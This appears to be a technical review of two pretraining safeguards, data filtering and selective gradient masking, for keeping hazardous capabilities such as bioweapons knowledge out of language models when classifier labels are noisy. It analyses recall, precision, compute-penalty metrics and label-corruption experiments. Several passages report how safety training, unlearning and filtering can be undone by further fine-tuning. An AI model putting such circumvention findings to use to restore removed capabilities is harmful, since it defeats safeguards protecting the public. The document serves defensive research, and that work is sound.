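# Data filtering and selective gradient masking when labels for hazardous text are noisy or incomplete

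## The two methods and the ways labels go wrong

Data filtering and selective gradient masking are two ways of training a language model so that it ends up without some hazardous capability, such as knowledge that would help a person build a biological weapon. Both act during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Both need a classifier to label the text that teaches the hazardous capability. With perfect labels, data filtering, which deletes the labeled text, is hard to beat. Real classifiers miss some hazardous text and flag some harmless text, and the case for gradient masking rests almost entirely on how the two methods compare when the labels contain these errors.

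### Why act before the capability exists

Developers' other safeguards include training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers over its inputs and outputs, and "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. All of these start from a model that already has the capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on safeguards that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, and that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. Unlearning is not much more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and found that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently reversed them. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities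 with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the safety classifier and retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that developers have sometimes cited pretraining filtering to justify releasing weights. Developers of closed models also have an interest in pretraining filtering, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists among five current safeguard practices.

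A model that was prevented from learning hazardous material in training can still gain the missing capability later. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences, then restored the lost performance in their largest model for about $80 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when a user pasted it into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues, who developed selective gradient masking, expect their models to have the same weakness.

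### The two methods

Data filtering deletes the marked text before training starts. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic by using a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold. Moving the threshold trades safety against usefulness. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens, either by dropping the training signal for a flagged token while leaving it visible as context, or by replacing it with a placeholder. Either way, the model is not trained to predict the text that the classifier flagged.

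Selective gradient masking (SGTM) keeps the flagged text and trains on it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small group of parameters for the hazardous subject and let flagged text change only those. In their experiments, the group was one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. This step, called ablation, removes whatever those parameters learned and leaves the shared parameters in place. SGTM is a form of gradient routing, a family of methods that use a training example's label to decide which parameters it may update. Another member is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a separate small module for each sensitive subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built it, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, as much to control access as to remove knowledge.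 A vetted virologist could use the model with its virology module, and the public could use the same model without it. The developer would pay for only one training run, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each version of the model.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Forget data is text that teaches the unwanted capability, whether or not a classifier has found it. Retain data is all the other training text (some papers call it "core" data). Label recall is the share of forget data that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of retain data that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged text that really is forget data. It depends on how common forget data is to begin with. If $p$ is the forget share of the corpus, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

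$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Hazardous text is rare, so $p$ is small and the second term in the denominator tends to dominate. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000, or 1%, are hazardous. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier at a cautious threshold and an aggressive one.

| | Cautious threshold | Aggressive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
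| False positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 19,800 | 79,200 |
| All documents flagged | 29,300 | 89,100 |
| Precision | about 32% | about 11% |

At the cautious threshold, the classifier correctly classifies about 98% of harmless documents, but two thirds of the documents it flags are harmless. The aggressive threshold catches 400 more hazardous documents but flags 59,400 more harmless ones, or roughly 150 for each additional hazardous document caught. The number of hazardous documents missed also grows with the size of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on about 410 million documents. If 1% of a corpus that size were hazardous, filtering with 95% recall would leave about 205,000 hazardous documents in it.

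Developers can reasonably prefer the right-hand column. O'Brien and colleagues over-filtered to keep misses low. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, close to the 8.9% in the imaginary case.

The formula also shows why a precision figure quoted without its base rate can mislead. The keyword list behind that filter reached 44% precision on a test set in which about 36% of documents were forget data, a far higher share than in an ordinary web crawl.

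### Four ways a label can fail

Filtering handles missed hazardous documents worse than any other labelling error. A missed document stays in the training text, where every parameter in the model can learn from it. Under gradient routing, a missed document can also update the whole network, but the hope is that the model will learn it mostly in the removable parameters, because training on labelled examples has already specialised them in the subject. This tendency is called absorption.

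Wrongly flagged documents reduce general capability under both methods, but in different ways. A filter removes the document, and the developer can replace it with other text. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it matched the unfiltered one in size. With SGTM, the document still uses training compute, but what the model learns from it goes into parameters that the developer later sets to zero. Under both methods, the loss probably affects some subjects more than others. O'Brien and colleagues' list of 6,178 blocked terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and their strong filter removes a document that contains just two blocked terms. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an over-aggressive weapons filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

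Some documents have no correct document-level label. If an otherwise harmless page contains a hazardous passage, a document-level classifier must either miss the passage or discard the whole page. Missing it matters because models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up basic French even though its training documents were in English and only occasionally contained a few French words. Token-level filtering is meant to address this problem, but it needs much finer labels, which are also noisy. No labelling scheme can catch all the text that contributes to a capability, because some of it contains none of the relevant knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to assist a harmful synthesis.

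Finally, a classifier may be unsure, or a developer may have labelled only part of the corpus. A filter must either keep or delete the uncertain text, and a wrong choice produces one of the errors in the table. When Roland and colleagues withheld half of the labels in one experiment, their filtering baseline treated all unlabelled text as harmless. Gradient routing has a third option, which is to let unlabelled text train the whole network, including the removable parameters.

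Shilov and colleagues simulate label error by moving missed forget data into the unlabelled set. Confidently labelling that data "harmless" would be a harsher test, because SGTM switches off the removable parameters when it trains on text with that label, so those parameters could not absorb anything from the missed data.

### How to measure what a model has lost

The basic measurement is cross-entropy loss on text held out from training, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 7 for the right token, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20. Forget loss is the loss on forget text, and retain loss is the loss on retain text. Good removal means a high forget loss and a low retain loss. Neither loss means much alone. A model that is bad at everything also has a high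 forget loss, so the fair comparison is between forget losses at the same retain loss.

Loss is an imperfect proxy for capability. A network can have a very high loss after ablation merely because it now assigns tiny probabilities to the subject's vocabulary, so Shilov and colleagues apply a small trained correction to the model's output scores before measuring loss. Rathi and Radford point out that loss makes token filtering look better than it is, because the method intervenes directly on the training signal for the subject's tokens. They also give their largest models multiple-choice and free-response tests. Roland and colleagues rely on loss as a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, but acknowledge that it may be an incomplete measure.

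Raw differences in loss are also hard to interpret. Going from 10 to 9 takes a model very little training, and going from 3 to 2 takes a great deal. Researchers therefore convert a loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. Roland and colleagues define the compute ratio of a model $M$ on a dataset $D$ as

$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}},D)\big)}.$$

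Here $\ell(M,D)$ is the loss of model $M$ on dataset $D$, and $M_{\mathrm{BL}}$ is the baseline, an ordinary model trained on everything. The curve $L_D(s)$ gives the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps, so its inverse gives the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on everything retained and 0 on everything removed.

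Even perfect labels can't bring the score down to zero in practice, because general language skill carries over to any subject. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories, a model never trained on a given story topic still scored 0.65 on it.

The compute penalty is 1 minus the ratio, so a ratio of 0.6 is a penalty of 40%. The penalty is negative when a model does better than the baseline on some kind of text.

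Everything then hangs on the curve. Roland and colleagues fit

$$L_D(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

to about 100 evenly spaced measurements from each baseline run, pooling the repeated runs at a given model size. A small $\alpha$ means that loss falls slowly, and then a modest gap in loss becomes a huge gap in compute. Take $s_0=0$ and a model whose loss is 10% above the baseline's. With $\alpha=0.1$ the ratio comes out at about 0.39, and with $\alpha=0.05$ at about 0.15. These exponents are invented, but they show how far the verdict on a single model can move with the slope of the reference curve.

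Shilov and colleagues build their reference curve from four baseline models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, each trained to completion on about 20 tokens per parameter. They fit a power law through the four final losses, separately for each kind of test text. A point partway down their curve therefore represents a smaller model that has finished training, whereas on Roland and colleagues' curve it represents a full-sized model partway through training.

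The two measures should give different results. A large model stopped early usually needs more compute to reach a given loss than a small model trained to the end. The same forget loss would therefore tend to produce a lower ratio on Shilov and colleagues' measure than on Roland and colleagues', making the removal look more effective. A 40% penalty for SGTM is therefore not equivalent to a ratio of 0.6 for GRAM, even though 1 minus 0.4 is 0.6.

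Rathi and Radford use a third conversion. They interpolate between fully trained baseline models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and report a "compute slowdown", the factor by which filtering reduces the model's effective compute. Arithmetically, a 100-fold slowdown is a ratio of 0.01 and a penalty of 99%. Their conversion is closer to Shilov and colleagues' than to Roland and colleagues'. But the text, model sizes and baselines all differ, so comparisons between methods are safest within a single paper.

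## Experiments that corrupt the labels of a data filter

Most filtering experiments use the best classifier the researchers could build, so the only label errors are that classifier's own mistakes. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels and trained models on the resulting data. Their work is the main evidence on how label errors affect filtering. Two earlier filters, both for weapons-related text, show what these errors look like in practice and how hard they are to count.

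### Counting the errors of a real filter

O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first stage of their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. A language model generated candidate terms from 15,231 papers on the hazardous topics. The list kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences came from such papers, in a collection that also included general biology papers. In an optional second stage, a small text classifier (a fine-tuned ModernBERT) checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. Running both stages added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

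In testing, the list alone, without the classifier, had 44% precision and 98% recall. That means it caught about 10,600 of the 10,809 forget documents and wrongly flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 69%. The harmless test documents were mostly biology papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages that the list had already flagged, so this rate overstates how much harmless text the list would remove from a web crawl. On the actual pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of documents.

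The make-up of the test set matters more for recall. The keyword list had already flagged every web page in the set, so it could not miss any of them. The set left out hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms. The test could therefore detect misses only in scientific papers and in lectures, exams and articles that a language model had written from those papers. The filter's recall on ordinary web text is unknown and could well be below 98%.

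Precision on web text is easier to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model judge about 75,000 of the flagged web pages, and it labeled about 11% as forget data. If that sample is typical, the list deletes about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one.

The classifier is meant to reduce that waste, but O'Brien and colleagues set its threshold very low, so it removes a document if any part scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents used for annealing, a short final phase of training on higher-quality text. The keyword list alone removed 9.36%, and the two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

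The table gives scores for models trained with each combination of filters. The two hazardous-knowledge tests use multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, and guessing scores 25% on both. In the cloze version, the prompt doesn't list the options together, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the general average combines it with three tests of common sense and reading.

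| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
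| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters reduced hazardous knowledge by similar amounts, and none reduced other capabilities much. Deleting everything the list flagged lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the general average by half a point. The small differences between filters are weak evidence that one is better than another. For example, nearly all of the gain in the best general average comes from a 7-point increase on one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

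So false positives did little harm here, where the researchers could replace deleted documents with other text. These models provide little evidence about misses, because all four filters were designed for high recall. The filter with the 0.5 threshold would have been a useful contrast, but the benchmark comparison leaves it out.

A classifier's test score also does not reliably predict how well it will filter. Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. This cut a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They also tried adding a second classifier, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best test result of all their classifiers, an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96. Yet the model trained on the combined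 filter's output scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real pretraining text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show dangerous capabilities. Biology is the most vulnerable part of the retain data because it is closest to medicine. The border of medicine is partly conventional. They classify virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy.

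Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They broke this activity down with a sparse autoencoder into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They chose 600 medical features and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier's output matches these labels about 89% of the time. Since the labels contain mistakes, its true error rate could be higher or lower than 11%.

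Working with tokens has an advantage over working with documents because medical text is spread across most documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. So even if every document label is correct, a document filter deletes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it leaves the medical tokens in the other 82% of documents.

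Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. At the same medical loss, token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss.

The difference grew with model size. In the largest models, replacing flagged tokens with a placeholder produced a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, against about 30-fold for document filtering. The first figure deserves some caution because it seems to depend on extending the baseline curve below its smallest model. Compute-optimal training lengthens the run in proportion to the model's size, so total compute grows roughly with the square of size, and baseline models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters span a factor of only about 900 in compute. The ranking of the two methods doesn't depend on that extrapolation.

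Tests of the largest models' answers support the ranking. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. The methods differed more clearly in open-ended answers. When the models were asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model's answer included contaminated food, while the answer from one of the token-filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

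Filtering becomes more effective with scale because an unfiltered model keeps improving on the forget domain while a filtered one improves much more slowly. Maiwald and colleagues saw this in protein models too. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the gains with and without filtering were almost identical.

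However, medicine is a broad target, so these results may overstate how well the method would work on narrower ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. A filter for one class of weapons would also have far fewer forget tokens to detect than one for medicine.

### Flipping labels at random

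To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best one and flipped each with probability $r$, turning forget into retain and retain into forget. A label can end up correct in two ways: either the classifier was right and the label stayed as it was, or the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the error rate is

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

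With $a = 0.89$, this simplifies to $0.11 + 0.78r$. The error rate is 11% with no flips, about 19% at a flip rate of 0.1, and 50% at 0.5, where the labels carry no information.

Rathi and Radford trained a series of models, with up to 521 million parameters, at each noise level. Even a small rise in the error rate above that of the best labels made filtering much less effective, while further errors had less additional effect. They describe the relationship between label error and compute slowdown as a power law.

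A simplified calculation shows why the curve might have this shape. Suppose the model learns medicine only from the medical text that the filter misses, and the slowdown equals one divided by the share missed. Raising that share from 1% to 2% halves the slowdown from 100 to 50, but raising it from 40% to 50% only lowers the slowdown from 2.5 to 2.

The flips create both misses and false positives, in proportions that depend on the base rate, so they do not isolate the effect of recall. If 10% of a corpus's tokens are forget data and the labels start out perfect, a flip rate of 0.1 lets through forget tokens amounting to 1% of the corpus and wrongly flags retain tokens amounting to 9%. Although false positives outnumber misses nine to one in this example, the misses are the more likely cause of the weaker removal, because deleting random harmless tokens does not teach a model medicine.

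*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) did separate the two kinds of error, but for a different method called inoculation prompting. Researchers fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted trait and attach a prompt that asks for the trait, so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. Labels determine which examples get the prompt. Missing 5% of the relevant examples raised the measured spillover of the unwanted trait by about 7 points, missing 25% raised it by 21, and missing 50% raised it by 37. The early misses were again the most damaging, with the first 5% adding about 1.5 points of spillover per percentage point missed and later ones adding 0.6 to 0.7. False positives made comparatively little difference, and in some settings they reduced the spillover. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so it supports the reading of the flip experiment but does not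 settle it.

Rathi and Radford also compared six classifiers whose F1 scores on the test set varied from 0.81 to 0.89 for ordinary reasons, such as smaller size or less suitable training. They adjusted each one to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and the more accurate classifiers made better filters. Their test documents came from the same source as the pretraining text, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues saw when they added their best-scoring classifier. A test score is probably a fair guide to filtering only when the test documents and pretraining text share a source.

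Neither experiment tests what happens when errors cluster by topic. Random flips let through a little text on every medical topic, whereas a real classifier might catch nearly everything about surgery but miss most text about rare infections.

Misses can also be concentrated in one part of training. When Rathi and Radford left the filter off for the first 40% of training, the filter became about ten times less effective. A developer can't make up for poor labels early in a run by switching to good ones later.

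### Lowering the threshold

Rathi and Radford propose that developers with a mediocre classifier set its threshold low enough to catch almost all of the forget data, accept the loss of much of the retain data, and then train a larger model on more text to recover the lost capability. For example, if the filter removes 99.9% of forget data and 60% of retain data, a larger training run can compensate for the lost retain data, but even a much larger run would leave the model little forget data to learn from.

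Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with progressively lower filter thresholds. With enough scale, the more aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss, but they also raised the retain loss at any given model size. Rathi and Radford plot this increase but do not quantify it, so it is unclear how much compute would recover the lost capability.

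They conclude that bad classifiers can still be effective filters, but the experiment does not fully support this, because the labels came from their best classifier, run at unusual thresholds. They did not try to repair the randomly flipped labels, and a lower threshold could not have repaired them, because a random flip is unrelated to the classifier's score. Lowering the threshold catches forget text that the classifier was unsure about, but leaves in the corpus any that it confidently judged harmless.

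The repair also requires spare compute and spare text. Rathi and Radford frame it as a result for developers with unlimited compute. A developer already training on most of the good biology text could not replace what an aggressive filter deletes. O'Brien and colleagues used a milder version of the same approach by choosing a very low threshold, and it worked with few visible drawbacks. But they removed only about 5% of documents from one phase of training, and they had other scientific text to replace them.

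### Training a classifier on weak labels

A developer might train a better classifier from bad labels instead of tolerating a bad classifier. Rathi and Radford tried this in two ways, and token classifiers did well in both.

One experiment replaced the token labels with coarser ones. A language model labeled whole sentences or documents, and every token inherited the label of its sentence or document. This introduces many errors, since half of the tokens in a typical medical document are not medical. Classifiers trained on these labels were still only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. They were also only slightly worse as filters, although the gap grew with model size. A developer who can label documents but not tokens could therefore still build a usable token filter.

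The other test used labels from a weak classifier. Rathi and Radford built this classifier on a 13-million-parameter model, trained it on limited data, and used it to label new text. They then trained a second classifier, built on a 224-million-parameter model, using only those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one for tokens but consistently worse for documents.

They do not establish why, but one reason may be the number of examples. The larger token classifier trained on at most about 4.1 million labeled tokens and the larger document classifier on at most about 64,000 documents, so random mistakes had more chance to cancel out in the token labels. The practical benefit is less certain than in the test with coarser labels, because the weak-teacher experiment measured only the classifiers' accuracy and did not include pretraining a language model on text that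 the improved classifier had filtered.

### The missing comparison with gradient masking

Nobody appears to have compared token filtering with gradient masking using the same noisy labels. Rathi and Radford discuss gradient routing as a way to reduce the number of labels needed, but they did not test it. Roland and colleagues compared gradient routing with filtering when half of the labels were missing, but their labels applied to whole datasets and their baseline did not filter individual tokens. *DETER* (2026) combines document or token filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from medical knowledge. Its experiments, on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, did not systematically vary classifier quality.

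The omission matters because token filtering is a much stronger baseline than document filtering. If gradient masking beats a document filter when labels are poor, part of its advantage may come from the filter's coarseness, and a token filter with the same classifier might perform as well. However, the flip experiment suggests that token filtering loses much of its effectiveness with the first few label errors. Absorption should help gradient masking most under those conditions, provided that the labeled text is enough to specialize the removable parameters.

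## How selective gradient masking confines what flagged text teaches

To apply selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues divide an ordinary transformer's parameters into removable and shared sets before training.

### Splitting the network

A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads carry information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately through a wide layer of hidden units. In a model with 64 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each of the 12 blocks. The removable parameters total about 1.2 million, less than 2% of the model.

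Hidden units are easy to remove because an MLP simply adds up their contributions. Its output for an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sigma\big(xW_1^{\text{sh}}+b_1^{\text{sh}}\big)W_2^{\text{sh}}+\sigma\big(xW_1^{\text{rm}}+b_1^{\text{rm}}\big)W_2^{\text{rm}}+b_2,$$

where "sh" marks the shared parameters and "rm" the removable ones. The matrix $W_1$ (the up-projection) and the function $\sigma$ determine how active each hidden unit is. The matrix $W_2$ (the down-projection) determines what an active unit adds to the output. Setting the removable matrices to zero deletes the second term and leaves the others as they were. Attention heads also add their contributions together, so the same trick works for them.

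Nearly everything else is shared, including the final bias $b_2$ and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The split has small exceptions. Flagged text can adjust the normalization layers, which remain after ablation. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues also let text in both languages update the embeddings, because many Spanish tokens never occur in English text.

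### What each kind of text can change

The method sorts training text into three streams: text that the classifier confidently flags as forget data, text that it confidently labels harmless, and everything else, which counts as unlabelled. Write $\theta_{\text{rm}}$ for the removable parameters, $\theta_{\text{sh}}$ for the shared ones, and $\ell(x;\theta_{\text{rm}},\theta_{\text{sh}})$ for the model's loss on a document $x$. In its simplest form, a training step moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g(x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and

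$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\big(\nabla_{\text{rm}}\,\ell(x;\theta_{\text{rm}},\theta_{\text{sh}}),\;0\big) & \text{flagged}\\[4pt]\big(0,\;\nabla_{\text{sh}}\,\ell(x;0,\theta_{\text{sh}})\big) & \text{confidently harmless}\\[4pt]\big(\nabla_{\text{rm}}\,\ell(x;\theta_{\text{rm}},\theta_{\text{sh}}),\;\nabla_{\text{sh}}\,\ell(x;\theta_{\text{rm}},\theta_{\text{sh}})\big) & \text{unlabelled.}\end{cases}$$

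The first entry in each pair is the change to the removable parameters and the second is the change to the shared ones.

| Text | Removable parameters during prediction | Updates removable parameters? | Updates shared parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Active | Yes | No |
| Confidently harmless | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | Active | Yes | Yes |

The whole network predicts flagged text, but only the removable parameters learn from it. The removable parameters can therefore rely on the shared ones for grammar and common vocabulary, and need to learn only what is particular to the subject. DEMix, an older modular design, instead gives each subject its own MLPs, and text on that subject passes through no others. When Roland and colleagues trained a DEMix model on children's stories, it reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the four topics with their own modules and 0.25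 on the rest. They attribute these low ratios to the lack of a common core, which forced each module to learn basic language from its own small share of the text.

During training on text confidently labelled harmless, the removable parameters are set to zero, as they will be after ablation. This trains the shared parameters to work without them. Otherwise, the shared parameters could come to depend on the removable ones, and ablation would then damage the model on every subject. Shilov and colleagues used this method on a random 25% of the English text in the bilingual experiment and 10% of the non-biology text in an experiment on Wikipedia. They trained on the rest of the retain data as if it were unlabelled. A developer therefore needs confident "harmless" labels for only a small part of the corpus.

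A parameter can keep changing after its gradient is set to zero, because optimizers such as AdamW, which Shilov and colleagues used, base each step partly on a running average of earlier gradients. Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, give each group of parameters its own optimizer so that they can skip the update for any group that a batch of text should not change.

### One missed document

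Suppose a web page gives useful detail about growing a dangerous virus, but in unusual vocabulary, and the classifier scores it just below the threshold. Under data filtering, the page stays in the corpus, and training on it shifts every parameter slightly. The finished model includes all of those parameters, so it retains whatever the page taught.

SGTM with the same classifier also misses the page. The page goes into the unlabelled stream and updates both the removable and the shared parameters, but absorption should leave much of what the model learns from it in the removable ones. Ablation deletes that part, and the leakage is what remains in the shared parameters.

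Whether SGTM improves on filtering depends on how the classifier labels the page. If the classifier had flagged it, filtering would have kept it out of training entirely, so SGTM could not have done better. If the classifier had confidently labelled it harmless, SGTM would have protected no better than filtering. A missed page probably also leaks more if it comes up in the first few steps of training, before the removable parameters have specialised, than if it comes up later.

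### The earlier method masked activations

SGTM is a revision of a method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced for controlling where a network stores what it learns. Their method changes backpropagation, the procedure that works backward from the loss to find how each part of the network contributed to it. Ordinarily, the gradient at an activation $v$ is a sum over the later activations $u$ that it feeds into. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ from one training example to another:

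$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, 0 blocks the learning signal, and a negative weight reverses it. The weights apply only to the backward pass, so they do not alter the forward pass that produces the model's predictions.

Cloud and colleagues applied this to language models in a procedure called Expand-Route-Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands.

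1. *Expand.* Add 64 new hidden units to the MLP in each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
2. *Route.* Train from scratch. For tokens typical of the forget stories, weaken or reverse the gradient that reaches the original hidden units in those five layers, while the new units learn normally.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the new units, then fine-tune the model very briefly on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

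The routing weight depends on how much more common a token is in forget stories than in retain stories. "Tree" appears only in forget stories and gets the lowest weight, −0.75, so the original units learn to predict it worse. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories. Cloud and colleagues' formula gives it a weight of about 0.27, so the original units still learn from it, but slowly. "Water" gets a weight of nearly 1.

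Expand-Route-Ablate has no equivalent of SGTM's harmless stream. The new units take part in every prediction during training, so the original network is never trained to predict without them. Ablating them can therefore do a lot of damage. In a separate experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Ablation raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Another 32 steps of training on web text repaired most of the general damage.

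### Why SGTM masks parameters

The main difference between the two methods is where they block the gradient. Consider a single MLP with hidden activity $h=\sigma(xW_1+b_1)$ and output $y=hW_2+b_2$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Backpropagation computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=h^{\top}\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\delta\,W_2^{\top}.$$

The gradient for the up-projection $W_1$ and the signal passed back to earlier layers both depend on $\partial L/\partial h$.

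When an activation mask sets $\partial L/\partial h$ to zero for the shared hidden units on a flagged document, the part of $W_1$ that belongs to those units gets no gradient, as intended. But the gradient for $W_2$ depends only on $h$ and $\delta$, and the mask changes neither. Flagged text therefore still updates the down-projections of the shared units, which remain in the model after ablation.

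The mask also distorts the gradient that reaches removable parameters in earlier layers, which it was not meant to affect. Earlier layers normally receive part of their gradient through the shared units, and the mask blocks that part. Some gradient still arrives through the removable units and the connections that bypass the MLP, but it is no longer the true gradient of the loss.

SGTM avoids both problems by running backpropagation in full, then discarding the gradients for the shared parameters. The removable parameters get the same gradient as in ordinary training, and the shared down-projections stay fixed. SGTM also applies the mask in every layer. In the story experiment, Cloud and colleagues masked only the MLPs in five layers, so the forget stories could still update the other three MLPs and all the attention heads. They had tried routing to attention heads, but ablation then hurt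 performance on retain data too much.

Shilov and colleagues compared several ways of masking to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, reserving the same number of heads and units for each. Activation-gradient masking was very inefficient. By the end of training, its losses on both biology and other subjects roughly matched those of a model only 20% of the way through training on data that excluded just the articles classified as biology. They also tested a version of SGTM that let flagged text update the down-projections. It finished with a lower retain loss than standard SGTM, but at any given retain loss it removed less biology than either standard SGTM or filtering. This is good evidence that the down-projections are a route for leakage.

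The comparison is weaker evidence about Expand-Route-Ablate as a whole, because Shilov and colleagues used activation masks of zero, whereas Cloud and colleagues used negative weights that varied by token. A carefully tuned version of the older procedure might have done better.

Activation masking is also more practical when labels vary from token to token. Each token has its own activations, so Cloud and colleagues could give every token a different mask. A parameter's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a batch, and one token's contribution can't be recovered from that sum, so SGTM has to process flagged text separately from other text. That is simple enough with document labels, but it would make SGTM harder to combine with the token-level labels that Rathi and Radford used for filtering.

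### The cost of strict confinement

The strict version of SGTM produces a model that is poor at biology even before ablation. Shilov and colleagues measured an 85% compute penalty on biology for the full network when they confined the biology text to one head and 64 hidden units per layer. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to offer the full model to vetted researchers, though not for one who only wants the capability gone.

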